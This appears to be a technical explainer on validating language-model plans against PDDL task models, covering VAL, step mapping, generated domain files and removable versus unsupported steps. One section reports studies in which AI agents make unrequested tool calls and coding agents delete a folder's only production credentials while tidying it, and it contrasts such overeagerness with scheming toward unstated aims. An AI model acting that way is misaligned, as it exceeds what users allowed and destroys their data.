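# Checking language-model-generated plans for unsupported or unjustified steps with symbolic validators

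## Plans, PDDL and two kinds of faulty step

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program takes a description of the present situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The usual language for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers created in the late 1990s so that competing planning programs could work on the same problems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead write plans in ordinary language. These plans often read well but may contain a step that cannot happen, such as walking through a locked door, or a step that does not help reach the goal.

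PDDL has exact rules for what an action requires and what it changes, so a program called a validator can check a PDDL plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes checking language models' plans against PDDL as established practice. This check involves three objects that are easy to confuse. The *written plan* is what the language model wrote, in prose or as a loose list. The *formal plan* is the same plan as a sequence of PDDL actions with named objects. The *task model* is the PDDL description of the available actions, the initial state and the goal.

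### A robot, a sample and a locked office

Suppose a robot must bring a sample to an office, and the office is locked. The robot starts in the lab, and so does the sample. Its hand is free, it has a key (which does not occupy the hand), and the lab and the archive are open. It can move to any open room, unlock a room if it has the key, grab an object, drop an object, and photograph the room it is in. A language model proposes this plan:

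1. Move from the lab to the archive.
2. Move from the archive back to the lab.
3. Unlock the office.
4. Grab the sample.
5. Photograph the lab.
6. Move from the lab to the office.
7. Drop the sample.

Steps 3, 4, 6 and 7 would have been enough.

Classical planning, the simplest and oldest kind, describes a situation as a set of facts called a *state*. The initial state here has six facts: the robot is in the lab, the sample is in the lab, the hand is free, the robot has the key, the lab is open, and the archive is open. An action has *preconditions*, the facts it requires, and *effects*, the facts it adds and removes. The goal is also a set of facts, here only that the sample is in the office. Any state containing that fact satisfies the goal, wherever the robot ends up and whatever else happened along the way.

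Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, give the standard definition, known as STRIPS after an early planning program. Each action *a* comes with three lists of facts, Pre(*a*), Add(*a*) and Del(*a*). The action is possible in a state *s* if every fact in Pre(*a*) belongs to *s*, and the state after it is

(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*),

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Grabbing the sample requires the robot and the sample to be in the same room and the hand to be free. It deletes "the sample is in the lab" and "the hand is free", and it adds "the robot holds the sample". The definition assumes a tame world. Actions always have the effects listed for them, the planner has full knowledge of the initial state, and nobody else moves the furniture.

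### The same task in PDDL

A PDDL task model has two parts, usually in separate files. As Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe the division, the domain file declares the kinds of fact and the actions, while the problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal of one particular task. One domain file can therefore serve many problems. In the robot's domain file, the action of moving could look like this:

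```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (open ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from)) (robot-at ?to)))
```

Names with a question mark are placeholders. Putting `lab` for `?from` and `office` for `?to` gives the concrete action `(move lab office)`, which requires the robot to be in the lab and the office to be open. The problem file supplies the rest:

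```
(define (problem deliver-sample)
  (:domain lab-building)
  (:objects lab archive office sample)
  (:init (robot-at lab) (item-at sample lab) (hand-free)
         (has-key) (open lab) (open archive))
  (:goal (item-at sample office)))
```

Translated into this vocabulary, the robot's plan becomes the following formal plan.

| Step | Formal action | Needs | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
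| 1 | `(move lab archive)` | robot-at lab; open archive | robot-at archive | robot-at lab |
| 2 | `(move archive lab)` | robot-at archive; open lab | robot-at lab | robot-at archive |
| 3 | `(unlock office)` | has-key | open office | nothing |
| 4 | `(grab sample lab)` | robot-at lab; item-at sample lab; hand-free | holding sample | item-at sample lab; hand-free |
| 5 | `(photograph lab)` | robot-at lab | photographed lab | nothing |
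| 6 | `(move lab office)` | robot-at lab; open office | robot-at office | robot-at lab |
| 7 | `(drop sample office)` | robot-at office; holding sample | item-at sample office; hand-free | holding sample |

The problem file does not say that the office is locked, and it does not need to, because any fact missing from the `:init` list counts as false, as Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains. This convention keeps files short, but it also means that a true fact left out by mistake is treated as false. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a delivery task in which a language model declared the package, the truck, the start and the destination correctly but left out the road between two locations. The file was grammatical and looked plausible, yet no truck could move and the task had no solution. In the robot's case, forgetting `(open archive)`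 would make step 1 impossible according to the file.

The language's manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), also specifies that facts stay as they were unless an action's effects mention them, and that an effect deletes a fact by asserting its negation. If `move` lacked the effect `(not (robot-at ?from))`, the robot would be in two rooms at once after its first trip. PDDL allows this because names like `robot-at` and `open` have no built-in meaning beyond how the actions and initial facts use them.

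Ghallab and colleagues intended PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice about which actions to use for which goals. A task model therefore describes what the robot can do, but not what is sensible or what its owner would permit, unless somebody has written the permission in as a precondition.

### Unsupported steps and removable steps

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan *executable* if each action is possible in the state that the earlier actions produce. They call it a *valid plan* if the goal also holds at the end. The robot's seven-step plan is valid, even with the detour and the photograph.

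An *unsupported step* is a step with a precondition that does not hold when the step is due to run. Deleting step 3 from the robot's plan makes the move to the office unsupported, because nothing has unlocked the office. Putting the unlocking step after the move causes the same fault, even though all seven steps are still there. A plan can also fail without any unsupported step. Without step 7, the robot can execute every remaining step, but it ends up in the office still holding the sample, so the goal is not met.

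How a mistake shows up depends partly on how the task model is written. In the 1998 manual's worked example, a briefcase carries things between home and work. Packing an object works only if the object and the briefcase are in the same place, but the example makes this a condition on the effect, not a precondition. A plan that packs a dictionary into a briefcase in another building therefore has no unsupported step. The action runs but changes nothing, and the error appears only later, when the dictionary doesn't arrive. If the shared location were a precondition, the packing step would be unsupported.

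A *removable step* is one that can be deleted from a valid plan, alone or together with others, leaving the plan valid. Such steps are also called unjustified, redundant or, in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993), "useless". Photographing the lab is removable on its own, but the two steps of the trip to the archive are removable only together. Deleting only step 1 makes step 2 fail, because the robot is not in the archive. Deleting only step 2 leaves the robot in the archive when it should be grabbing the sample. Fink and Yang give a similar example, a plan to boil water that fills a cup, empties it, refills it and puts it in the microwave. The emptying and refilling can be deleted together but not separately. Fink and Yang distinguish several degrees of justification, the strictest of which is the *perfectly justified plan*, a valid plan with no removable steps.

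Whether a step can be removed depends on the task model as much as on the plan. Fink and Yang point out that boiling the water is a necessary part of making tea unless the water in the kettle is already hot. If the robot's goal also included a photograph of the lab, step 5 would be necessary.

A plan can also be longer than necessary without containing any removable steps. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning for language models, relies on the fact that every action in a shortest plan is justified, but a plan in which every action is justified may not be the shortest. Suppose the robot unlocks the office, grabs the sample, carries it to the archive, goes from there to the office and drops it. Four steps would be enough, but no steps can be deleted from these five without making the plan invalid, because the last move starts from the archive. Shortening the plan requires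 replacing the two moves with one that goes directly to the office.

The *causal link* connects the two faults. It is a record that one step, or the initial state, supplies a fact that a later step or the goal needs. Step 3 supplies `(open office)` to step 6, and step 7 supplies `(item-at sample office)` to the goal. *The Partial Order Causal Link Search Space* (2019), a set of teaching slides from Linköping University, treats the initial state as a fake first action whose effects are the initial facts, so the key and the free hand also have a supplier. The slides also require the fact to stay true from when it is supplied until it is used. An unsupported step is one with a need that no intact link meets.

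A redundant action can still have a causal link, for instance when the fact it supplies was already true, as Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023) point out in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*. In the detour, step 1 supplies `(robot-at archive)` to step 2, and step 2 supplies `(robot-at lab)` to the step that grabs the sample, which the goal depends on. Both steps have causal links, but the robot was in the lab to begin with, so neither is needed. Defining removable steps as those that supply nothing to a later step or the goal would therefore catch the photograph but miss the detour.

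So the two faults need different tests. To find an unsupported step, a program executes the plan once from the start and compares each step's preconditions with the current state. To find removable steps, it has to consider the plans that remain after various deletions, and even a seven-step plan allows 127 ways to delete one or more steps. A validator that passes the robot's plan correctly shows that the plan works, but this is not evidence that the plan needs steps 1, 2 and 5.

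### Why a step that serves no stated goal matters

An unsupported step is clearly a problem, but a plan with a removable step still succeeds, so a reviewer might reasonably ignore it. One reason to examine such steps is that people who carry out an automatically generated plan want to understand the rationale behind it, as Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) observe in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a daily planner that tells its user to order a dozen donuts on a morning when the user is hurrying to get a free parking spot. The step looks unnecessary, but in their example it is required. Support analysis can show that an odd-looking step like this is needed, as well as identify steps that aren't.

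A step that really is idle has at least three possible explanations, and the formal plan is identical in all three cases. The photograph of the lab may be waste, a habit the model picked up from texts in which people document their work. The model may have misunderstood "bring the sample" to include recording where the sample came from. Or the photograph may serve an aim that nobody stated.

Studies suggest that AI agents, language models that act through software tools, often do more than a task requires. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare and compared the tools each model called with the smallest set sufficient for the request. For example, an agent asked for an account balance needs only one lookup but may also fetch the transaction history. All seven models exceeded the minimum, by about 0.7 calls per request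 on average. The minimum assumes a strictly literal reading of the request, and some users would welcome the extra calls, but human annotators rated most of them as unwanted or neutral. The models stayed close to the minimum when the request was precise, but used about 2.7 times the necessary tools when the same need was expressed vaguely. The extra calls therefore look more like guesses at an unclear request than signs of a hidden purpose.

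Guessing can still do harm, even when the plan reaches its goal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to tidy a folder that held some temporary files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four products tested completed the clean-up but also deleted the credentials. Written as a formal plan whose goal is that the temporary files are gone, this would be valid, but deleting the credentials would be a removable step. Across the benchmark's 500 scenarios, the one product that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the underlying model, and the other three in 5.4 to 27.7%.

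Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish such overeagerness from scheming by the model's goal. An overeager model oversteps while pursuing what the user asked for, whereas a scheming model pursues something else. Ramírez and Geffner showed how to infer an ideal agent's goal from its plan. A candidate goal explains an observed action if at least one optimal plan for that goal includes the action. Delivering the sample takes four steps, or five with the photograph, so delivery alone does not explain the photograph. "Deliver the sample and have a picture of the lab" needs five steps anyway, so that goal does explain it. The method assumes an agent that never wastes a step, which one cannot assume of a language model. A removable step is therefore a good reason to ask what the step is for, but weak evidence of a concealed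 aim.

### From written plan to verdict

The pipeline begins with a written plan and a task model, which may be written by people or generated by a language model. A translator, either a conventional program or another language model, turns the written plan into a formal plan. A validator, usually VAL, executes the formal plan on the task model and either passes it or reports where it fails. If the plan is valid, a further analysis looks for removable steps. The findings can go back to the language model as a request for revision, as in the LLM-Modulo framework of Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a version of the first stages in which the language model is given only a prose brief, without the PDDL behind it. Their extractor reads action lines from the model's answer or, if that fails, compiles short imperative sentences into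 actions. VAL then reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions. Every verdict applies to the formal plan and the task model, but the robot has to work in the actual building. If the translation is wrong, the checker may pass a plan that is faulty for the real task (a *false acceptance*) or fail one that is sound (a *false rejection*).

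## Turning a written plan into PDDL

A validator needs both the plan and the task in PDDL, and a language model may help produce either. *Step mapping* turns each step of the written plan into an action that the task model already contains, so that "go to the office" becomes `(move lab office)`. The other job is writing the task model itself from a description of the task. Both are called translating into PDDL, but a mapping error makes the validator check a different plan, while an error in the task model makes it check the plan against the wrong task.

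### Mapping written steps onto known actions

The simplest method is to prescribe a format in the prompt, for example one action per line followed by its objects, and read the lines with a short program. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark that gives language models planning tasks in English with added rules, such as keeping a green door locked throughout. It reports how many plans broke the format on tasks with one, five and ten such rules. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 broke it in at most 3% of plans in any setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke it in 10 to 96%, doing worst on a box-pushing puzzle with ten rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect in four of the five environments but broke the format in 70 to 81% of plans in the fifth, a set of household tasks. Newer models may comply better, but Gemini's results show that testing compliance in one domain is not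 enough to assume it in another.

When an answer strays from the format, a rule-based extractor, such as the one Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote for short imperative sentences, can still recover many steps. For the robot, one rule might turn "go to" or "walk to" plus a room name into `move`, and take the starting room from the previous step. The same sentence always gives the same action, and a person can read the rules to find out why. However, the rules can miss wording that nobody foresaw, such as "head over to the office with the sample".

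A language model handles free wording much better. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) uses one called MapAgent to rewrite plans in a simulator's vocabulary. MapAgent is given the plan, the permitted actions with their parameters, and the list of objects. The differences it has to resolve can look trivial. For example, a PDDL `move` usually has parameters for both the starting room and the destination, while the simulator's version has one only for the destination. In a test on plans known to be correct, 98.1% still solved the task after MapAgent rewrote them.

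That low error rate measures only damage to good plans. How often an extractor repairs bad plans matters just as much for checking. Suppose the written plan is "grab the sample, go to the office, drop the sample". A language model given a description of the locked office may add the missing unlocking step, and the validator then passes a plan that differs from the written one. Laule and colleagues also applied their mapping to plans that language models had written directly, so any such repair would have counted in those models' favour.

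A fourth method compares the written step with every known action, by meaning or by spelling, and picks the most similar one. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) mentions an earlier planner by Huang and colleagues that needs embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, for all possible actions. LexiCon compares spelling as a fallback.

### LexiCon's verifier, and a case where it changes the plan

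The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The misspelt step `grap sample lab` is one substitution away from `grab sample lab`. LexiCon's verifier works as follows:

1. If a step has the required format, extract the action from it. Otherwise, take the known action at the smallest edit distance.
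2. Apply the action to the current state. If this fails, report the plan as invalid and stop.
3. After the last step, check the goal. If it does not hold, report the plan as invalid.
4. Compare the plan's length with that of the shortest plan, and report it as optimal or suboptimal.

Mantenoglou and colleagues write the added rules in PDDL 3.0, a later version of the language that allows conditions on the whole course of events. A compiler then converts the task into an equivalent one without such conditions. A plan that breaks a rule fails in the compiled task, so the rules need no separate check.

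For typing errors, the fallback is sensible. But suppose a language model gives the robot this plan, ending with a reasonable precaution:

```
unlock office
grab sample lab
move lab office
drop sample office
lock office
```

The robot's task model has no action for locking a room. If the last step fails the format test for that reason, the verifier substitutes the nearest action, `unlock office`, which is two inserted letters away. Every other action is at least seven edits away. The substituted step can run because the robot has the key, but it changes nothing because the office is already unlocked. The sample is where it should be, so the verifier accepts the plan, though it labels the plan suboptimal because four steps would have been enough. The written plan ends with the office locked, while the formal plan unlocks it twice. A later search for removable steps would correctly flag the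 second unlocking, but the language model never proposed that step.

The substitution can also make a plan pass when it should fail. If the language model had written `lock office` as its first step by mistake, the verifier would have changed it to the step the plan needed. Limiting the permitted distance would not help, since an ordinary typing error can easily be two edits away from the intended step.

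Ties in edit distance cause a different problem. If the model writes `move office` and leaves out the starting room, the step is four edits from both `move lab office` and `move office lab`. If the second is chosen, the robot has to leave an office it has not yet entered, and a sound plan fails validation.

Mantenoglou and colleagues report how many plans needed the fallback, but not how often it chose an action other than the one the written step described. Such mismatches may be acceptable in a benchmark, where the aim is to avoid marking models down for spelling, but they are harder to accept when somebody wants to know whether a particular plan is safe to carry out.

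### Written steps with no matching action

Gaps like the missing locking action are to be expected, because people and language models put all sorts of steps in plans. In one of the household plans that GPT-4 wrote for Gestrin and colleagues, the last step is "Await further tasks". Another has the robot turn off the stove after a suitable amount of time. A classical planning domain has no waiting action unless someone adds one.

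A strict program rejects the plan and reports the step it could not map to an action. This makes the problem visible, but it also fails some plans over a harmless closing remark. A nearest-action program, such as LexiCon's verifier, replaces the step with the closest action. An extractor that collects only the lines it recognises omits the step silently.

Omitting a step such as "await further tasks" from the formal plan does no harm. But if the robot's task model had no `photograph` action, the step of photographing the lab would be left out, the validator would pass the remaining plan, and the search for removable steps could not flag the photograph. The steps most likely to be omitted are those the author of the task model did not expect, which are also the ones a reviewer would most want to ask about. Omission is harder to notice than substitution because it leaves no odd-looking action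 in the formal plan. A simple precaution is to keep each written step next to its formal action and list the steps that have none.

### How much of the task model the language model writes

So far the task model has been fixed. When a language model writes it, the amount it has to invent varies a great deal.

| The language model writes | It receives | What this means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
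| The goal | The domain file and the objects | `(item-at sample office)` |
| The problem file | The domain file and a description of the situation | Also where everything is and which rooms are open |
| The domain file | A description of the actions | What moving, unlocking and grabbing require and change |
| Both files | A description in ordinary language | All of the above |

Writing only the goal is the easiest of these tasks. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, studied it for video game testing, where hundreds of tests share one domain file and the initial state comes from the game. Employees of their company, most with no PDDL experience, wrote natural-language goals for eight domains. Of the 90 test goals, 45 had a correct PDDL version and 45 could not be expressed in the given domain. The researchers prompted the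 models to answer "Goal cannot be expressed" in such cases, with a short explanation.

With an earlier prompt, the models often produced a PDDL goal for a request that could not be expressed as one, so Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. They also replaced the full problem file with a list of objects, because accuracy fell when the file was long, and asked for simple goals, because convoluted ones were often wrong.

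| Model | Correct | Seconds per goal | Wrote a goal where none was possible | Refused a possible goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 15.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 8.3 | 3 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 11.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 4.1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 1.6 | 4 | 2 |

The ranking is tentative because the best and worst models differ by only three goals out of 90, and each model answered each goal once. The types of error are more informative. Most were misjudgments about whether a goal could be expressed, and only a few were wrong versions of an expressible goal. For plan checking, producing an unwarranted goal is worse than wrongly refusing to produce one, because the validator will test the plan against something nobody asked for.

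A language model that writes the whole problem file must also supply the objects and the initial state, so it may omit an initial fact or state a false one. In one of Gestrin and colleagues' tests, a robot has to fetch tools from the boot of a car to change a tyre, and the model's problem file wrongly declared the boot open. LLM+P, a 2023 system, generates whole problem files but, according to Laule and colleagues, needed a ready-made domain file and a worked example in the prompt. Planetarium, a large benchmark for generated problem files, also assumes fixed domains.

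Writing the domain file is even harder. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu tested nine models on about 100 domains in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, giving them descriptions of the facts and actions. On average, a parser accepted 32% of the domain files that the models wrote in one go and 65% of those they wrote one action at a time. With up to three rounds of correction, these figures rose to 87% and 93%.

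Acceptance by a parser is a weak test, though. Tantakoun and colleagues also compared each file with a reference version, using a score that penalises missing and superfluous items and reaches 100 for a perfect match. Even after correction, the action-by-action method averaged 64 for preconditions and 70 for effects. The score may be somewhat harsh, because two different files can describe the same behaviour. The gap between preconditions and effects is still plausible. As Tantakoun and colleagues suggest, it probably arises because descriptions usually state what an action does but leave much of what it requires to common sense. This is a problem for plan checking, because a validator can detect an unsupported step only if the domain file includes the requirement that the step fails to meet.

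Forcing the output to be grammatical PDDL does not solve this. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) had an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, write both files while software blocked any continuation that broke PDDL's grammar. Every file was grammatical, but 98% of the results were wrong in substance. Their other experiments used a newer model, so the comparison does not establish whether the grammar restriction itself made the results worse.

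### NL2Plan: building the model in stages

NL2Plan writes both files from a few sentences and then runs an ordinary planning program on them. Its purpose is to find plans, but a validator could use the same task model to check a plan that somebody else wrote. The construction has six stages:

1. The language model lists the types of object, such as truck, plane and city.
2. It arranges them in a hierarchy, in which trucks and planes are both vehicles.
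3. It describes the necessary actions in ordinary language.
4. It writes each action in PDDL, inventing the facts it needs along the way. Once all the actions exist, it writes each of them a second time with the full list of facts available.
5. It writes the objects, the initial state and the goal.
6. The planning program searches for a plan, or reports that it found none.

Automatic checks apply to stages 4 and 5. The checks on an action include whether every type and fact is defined, whether each fact has the right number and type of arguments, and whether a new fact's name clashes with an existing one. The checks on the problem file test whether the goal and the initial state refer only to existing objects and facts. The system sends each error back to the language model with a suggested fix. After eight error messages, it accepts the flawed output and moves on.

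These checks found errors in 78% of the actions, mostly wrong arguments. But they only test whether the files are internally consistent, so they can't detect when an action omits a requirement of the real task. To catch such omissions, NL2Plan uses a second language-model call with a checklist of questions, such as whether any necessary preconditions are missing. This call produced comments on 53% of the actions, and about a fifth of its advice would have made the action worse.

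With GPT-4, NL2Plan solved 10 of 15 tasks, while GPT-4 planning directly solved 2. The test was small, and Gestrin and colleagues gave NL2Plan some help. They generated each domain file for the easiest task and reused it for the harder ones, and in two domains they added missing types, facts and actions by hand. In a 2025 revision of the paper, they report on seven domains, five of them new, and find that NL2Plan does better than a language model that writes the files directly with a validator's help.

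The failures show which errors the checks can miss. In the tyre task, the domain file required a jack for lowering the car, when lowering the car should have given the jack back. In a puzzle about networks, the problem file recorded that A is a neighbour of B but not that B is a neighbour of A, even though the reviewer's checklist includes whether any fact should be symmetrical. The system reported that it had found no plan in two of the five failures and returned a wrong plan in the other three.

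### PDDLCoder: an agent with tools

NL2Plan always goes through the same stages. PDDLCoder instead lets a language model decide what to do next, for up to 50 rounds, much as a coding agent works on a program. It receives descriptions of the domain and the problem, plus the names and basic parameters of the actions. It has to work out the facts, preconditions and effects for itself, using several tools:

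- File tools create, read and edit the PDDL. VAL's parser examines every edit and blocks any that contain syntax errors.
- Syntax tools run VAL and the first phase of Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, which is stricter.
- A planning tool runs Fast Downward for up to a minute. It returns a plan or, if the task has no solution, details such as which actions could never run.
- A plan-feedback tool gives the resulting plan to a second language model, PlanAgent, which looks for conflicts with the original description.

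Laule and colleagues withheld the PDDL files from PlanAgent so that it would judge whether the plan makes sense instead of focusing on the files' details.

They tested PDDLCoder on 106 problems from four domains, giving each system one attempt per problem and running each final plan in a simulator that the agent could not consult. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems and their adaptation of NL2Plan solved 45.3%. The same model solved 74.5% when it planned directly, with an instruction to reason step by step. Results depended heavily on the language model, and PDDLCoder solved none of the problems with Llama 4 Scout.

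The adapted NL2Plan succeeded on 45% of problems and the direct planner on 74.5%, so a task model generated by this pipeline is a doubtful check on the direct planner's plans. Of the adapted NL2Plan's 58 failures, 34 were files that did not parse, which a user would notice. In 19 others, everything appeared to work, but the plan failed in the simulator.

The symbolic tools in PDDLCoder miss many errors that PlanAgent catches. Removing PlanAgent reduced the number of solved problems from 95 to 73 and raised the number of plans that failed in the simulator from 9 to 28. The loss was greatest in a domain where a robot arm sorts coloured rings on pegs. The domain description omits the rule that a ring cannot be pulled out from under another, and the generated files often allowed this move. VAL and Fast Downward did not flag the error because the files were consistent. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle,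 however, the system solved more problems without PlanAgent (17 of 20) than with it (15 of 20).

### Other target languages

PDDL is not the only possible target. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built a planning assistant for everyday users that checks plans with PRISM, a *model checker*, meaning a program that examines every state a system can reach. The user describes a task and its rules, for example that two relatives in conflict must not wait alone together. GPT-4 drafts a plan, and further GPT-4 calls sort the rules into templates and translate them into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In this notation, **G** means "in every state" and **F** means "at some later point", so "after baking the cheesecake, serve it at some point" becomes

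**G**(bakingCheesecake → **F** servingCheesecake).

More calls convert the rules and the plan into PRISM's language. The system then translates each rule back into English, and the user ticks it if it is right or asks for a new version. Users can also make a rule less strict with a slider, which makes the checker less likely to apply it.

In a study with 12 participants, Lee and colleagues removed one feature of the system at a time. When participants couldn't review the rules, they rated the system significantly less useful and satisfying, and five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules. The ratings measure participants' impressions, not whether the plans were correct.

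Reviewing a rule in English only helps if the English matches the formula, and a mismatch is easy to overlook. In one example from Lee and colleagues' own table of templates, the English describes a robot that cleans until it has finished or its battery is dead, but in the formula it cleans until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead. A robot with a charged battery satisfies the formula without cleaning anything. The user also confirms only the rules, not the language model's translation of the plan into PRISM.

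## What the validator VAL checks and what it lets through

Once the plan and the task model are both in PDDL, VAL can check the plan against the model by simulating it. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, trace the program to the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced several thousand plans that needed checking. Howey, Long and Fox also wanted a common standard, because few people read the formal definition of PDDL in detail, and two planners can each be provably correct under slightly different interpretations of it.

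### One pass through the plan

VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans. According to its documentation, King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, it parses and type-checks all of them before it validates anything. For a classical plan, the procedure has six stages:

1. Parse the files.
2. Check that each step names a declared action and gives it the right number and types of objects.
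3. Set the current state to the initial facts.
4. Test the next step's preconditions in the current state. If they do not hold, the plan fails.
5. Delete and add the facts listed in the step's effects. Return to stage 4 until no steps remain.
6. Test the goal in the final state.

At stage 2, VAL would reject `(lock office)`, the step that LexiCon's verifier turned into `(unlock office)`. But type checking helps only if the domain file declares types. The robot's file doesn't, so `(move lab sample)` would pass stage 2 and fail at stage 4, because `(open sample)` is not among the facts.

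Checking a plan takes very little time because VAL visits each step once and never searches. For the robot's seven steps, it tests 13 preconditions, makes 14 changes to the state and tests one goal fact. Doubling the length of the plan roughly doubles the work. Preconditions about all objects of some kind, such as "every door is shut", take longer because VAL has to check each object. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, timed VAL on plans from 27 competition domains. VAL took at most 0.63 seconds on any plan it finished checking.

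The table shows the main changes in the state as VAL works through the robot's plan.

| Step | Robot | Sample | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | lab | lab | locked |
| 1. `(move lab archive)` | archive | lab | locked |
| 2. `(move archive lab)` | lab | lab | locked |
| 3. `(unlock office)` | lab | lab | open |
| 4. `(grab sample lab)` | lab | in hand | open |
| 5. `(photograph lab)` | lab | in hand | open |
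| 6. `(move lab office)` | office | in hand | open |
| 7. `(drop sample office)` | office | office | open |

The plan passes because every step's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state contains `(item-at sample office)`. A human reader can spot the detour because the state after step 2 is identical to the initial one, but VAL does not compare a state with earlier ones. It also doesn't check whether anything later uses the photograph, so all three pointless steps pass.

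If step 3 is missing, VAL executes the two moves, the grab and the photograph, and then stops at `(move lab office)`. The robot is in the lab, as the action requires, but the state does not contain `(open office)`.

### What the error report contains

Without any options, VAL reports only that the plan has failed. The verbose option, `-v`, adds the failing action and what Howey and colleagues call plan repair advice, a list of changes to the state that would satisfy the action's precondition. For the robot, the advice is to set `(open office)` to true. The advice leaves out requirements that already hold. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine that meets all but one of a long list of requirements for starting, because nobody has switched it on.

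When a precondition can be met in more than one way, VAL's advice includes the alternatives. In an example from King's College London, Bob can read a book if he has it and it is open, or if it is not worth reading. Bob has a closed book that is worth reading, so VAL advises either opening the book or making it not worth reading. VAL derives this advice from the logic of the precondition, regardless of whether anyone can or should make the change.

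Knowing the missing fact isn't enough to tell what is wrong with the plan. VAL gives the same advice whether the unlocking step is absent or comes too late. If the robot's plan lacked step 2, the robot would still be in the archive when it should grab the sample, and VAL would advise making `(robot-at lab)` true. Someone following that advice could restore the return trip and get a valid plan with a pointless detour, when it would be better to delete the trip to the archive.

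One fault can also hide another, because VAL normally stops at the first failure. If the plan omits both unlocking the office and grabbing the sample, VAL reports only the locked office. With the `-c` option, VAL continues and also reports the attempt to drop a sample that the robot isn't holding.

### Durations, numbers and rules for the whole plan

The actions so far have been instantaneous, but VAL also handles *durative actions*, which have a start, an end and sometimes an *invariant*, a condition that must hold throughout. VAL splits each durative action into two instantaneous actions, one for the start and one for the end, and tests the invariant between them. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) gives the example of a passenger entering a lift, where the door must stay open the whole time. A plan in which the door closes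 while the passenger is stepping in is invalid, even if the door was open at the start.

VAL treats actions as simultaneous if their times differ by less than a tolerance (0.01 by default), and simultaneous actions must not interfere with each other. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that VAL may reject a valid plan if the user sets the tolerance too high.

Quantities that change continuously are harder to check. Howey and colleagues worked on plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar power charged it and other activities drained it. The charge can be high enough at the beginning and end of a period but too low in the middle, so VAL has to find where the curve crosses the limit. One of their illustrations requires that, at every time *t* between 0 and 10,

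*t*² − 9*t* + 14 ≥ 0, or 1 < *t* ≤ 8.

The inequality on the left holds up to *t* = 2 and again from *t* = 7, and the other condition holds in between, so the requirement is met throughout. VAL can solve such problems for polynomials and some exponential functions. The `-i` option makes VAL assume that conditions too complex to verify hold, so someone still has to check them when a plan passes.

VAL also checks rules about the whole course of a plan, written in PDDL 3.0. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, give the rule that no block may ever rest on a fragile block. A plan that puts a block there briefly and then removes it can reach its goal and still break the rule. In the robot's problem file, a similar rule could keep the robot out of the archive:

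```
(:constraints (always (not (robot-at archive))))
```

The seven-step plan would now fail because of its first step, but VAL would reject the detour because it is forbidden, not because it is pointless. VAL would still accept the photograph.

### Turning the report into data

Fan and colleagues used VAL's output to train language models to plan. Their software sorts each plan into one of five classes, listed here from worst to best with examples from the robot's task.

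| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Format error | A step written as "go to the archive" |
| Safety constraint violation | Entering the archive when a rule forbids it |
| Precondition violation | Moving to the locked office |
| Goal not satisfied | Leaving out the final drop |
| Success | The seven-step plan, if no rule forbids the archive |

A plan in a better class never receives a lower reward than one in a worse class. Within the classes for constraint and precondition violations, the reward rises with progress, measured as the position of the first violation divided by the length of a reference solution. For plans that fail to reach the goal, progress is the fraction of goal facts achieved.

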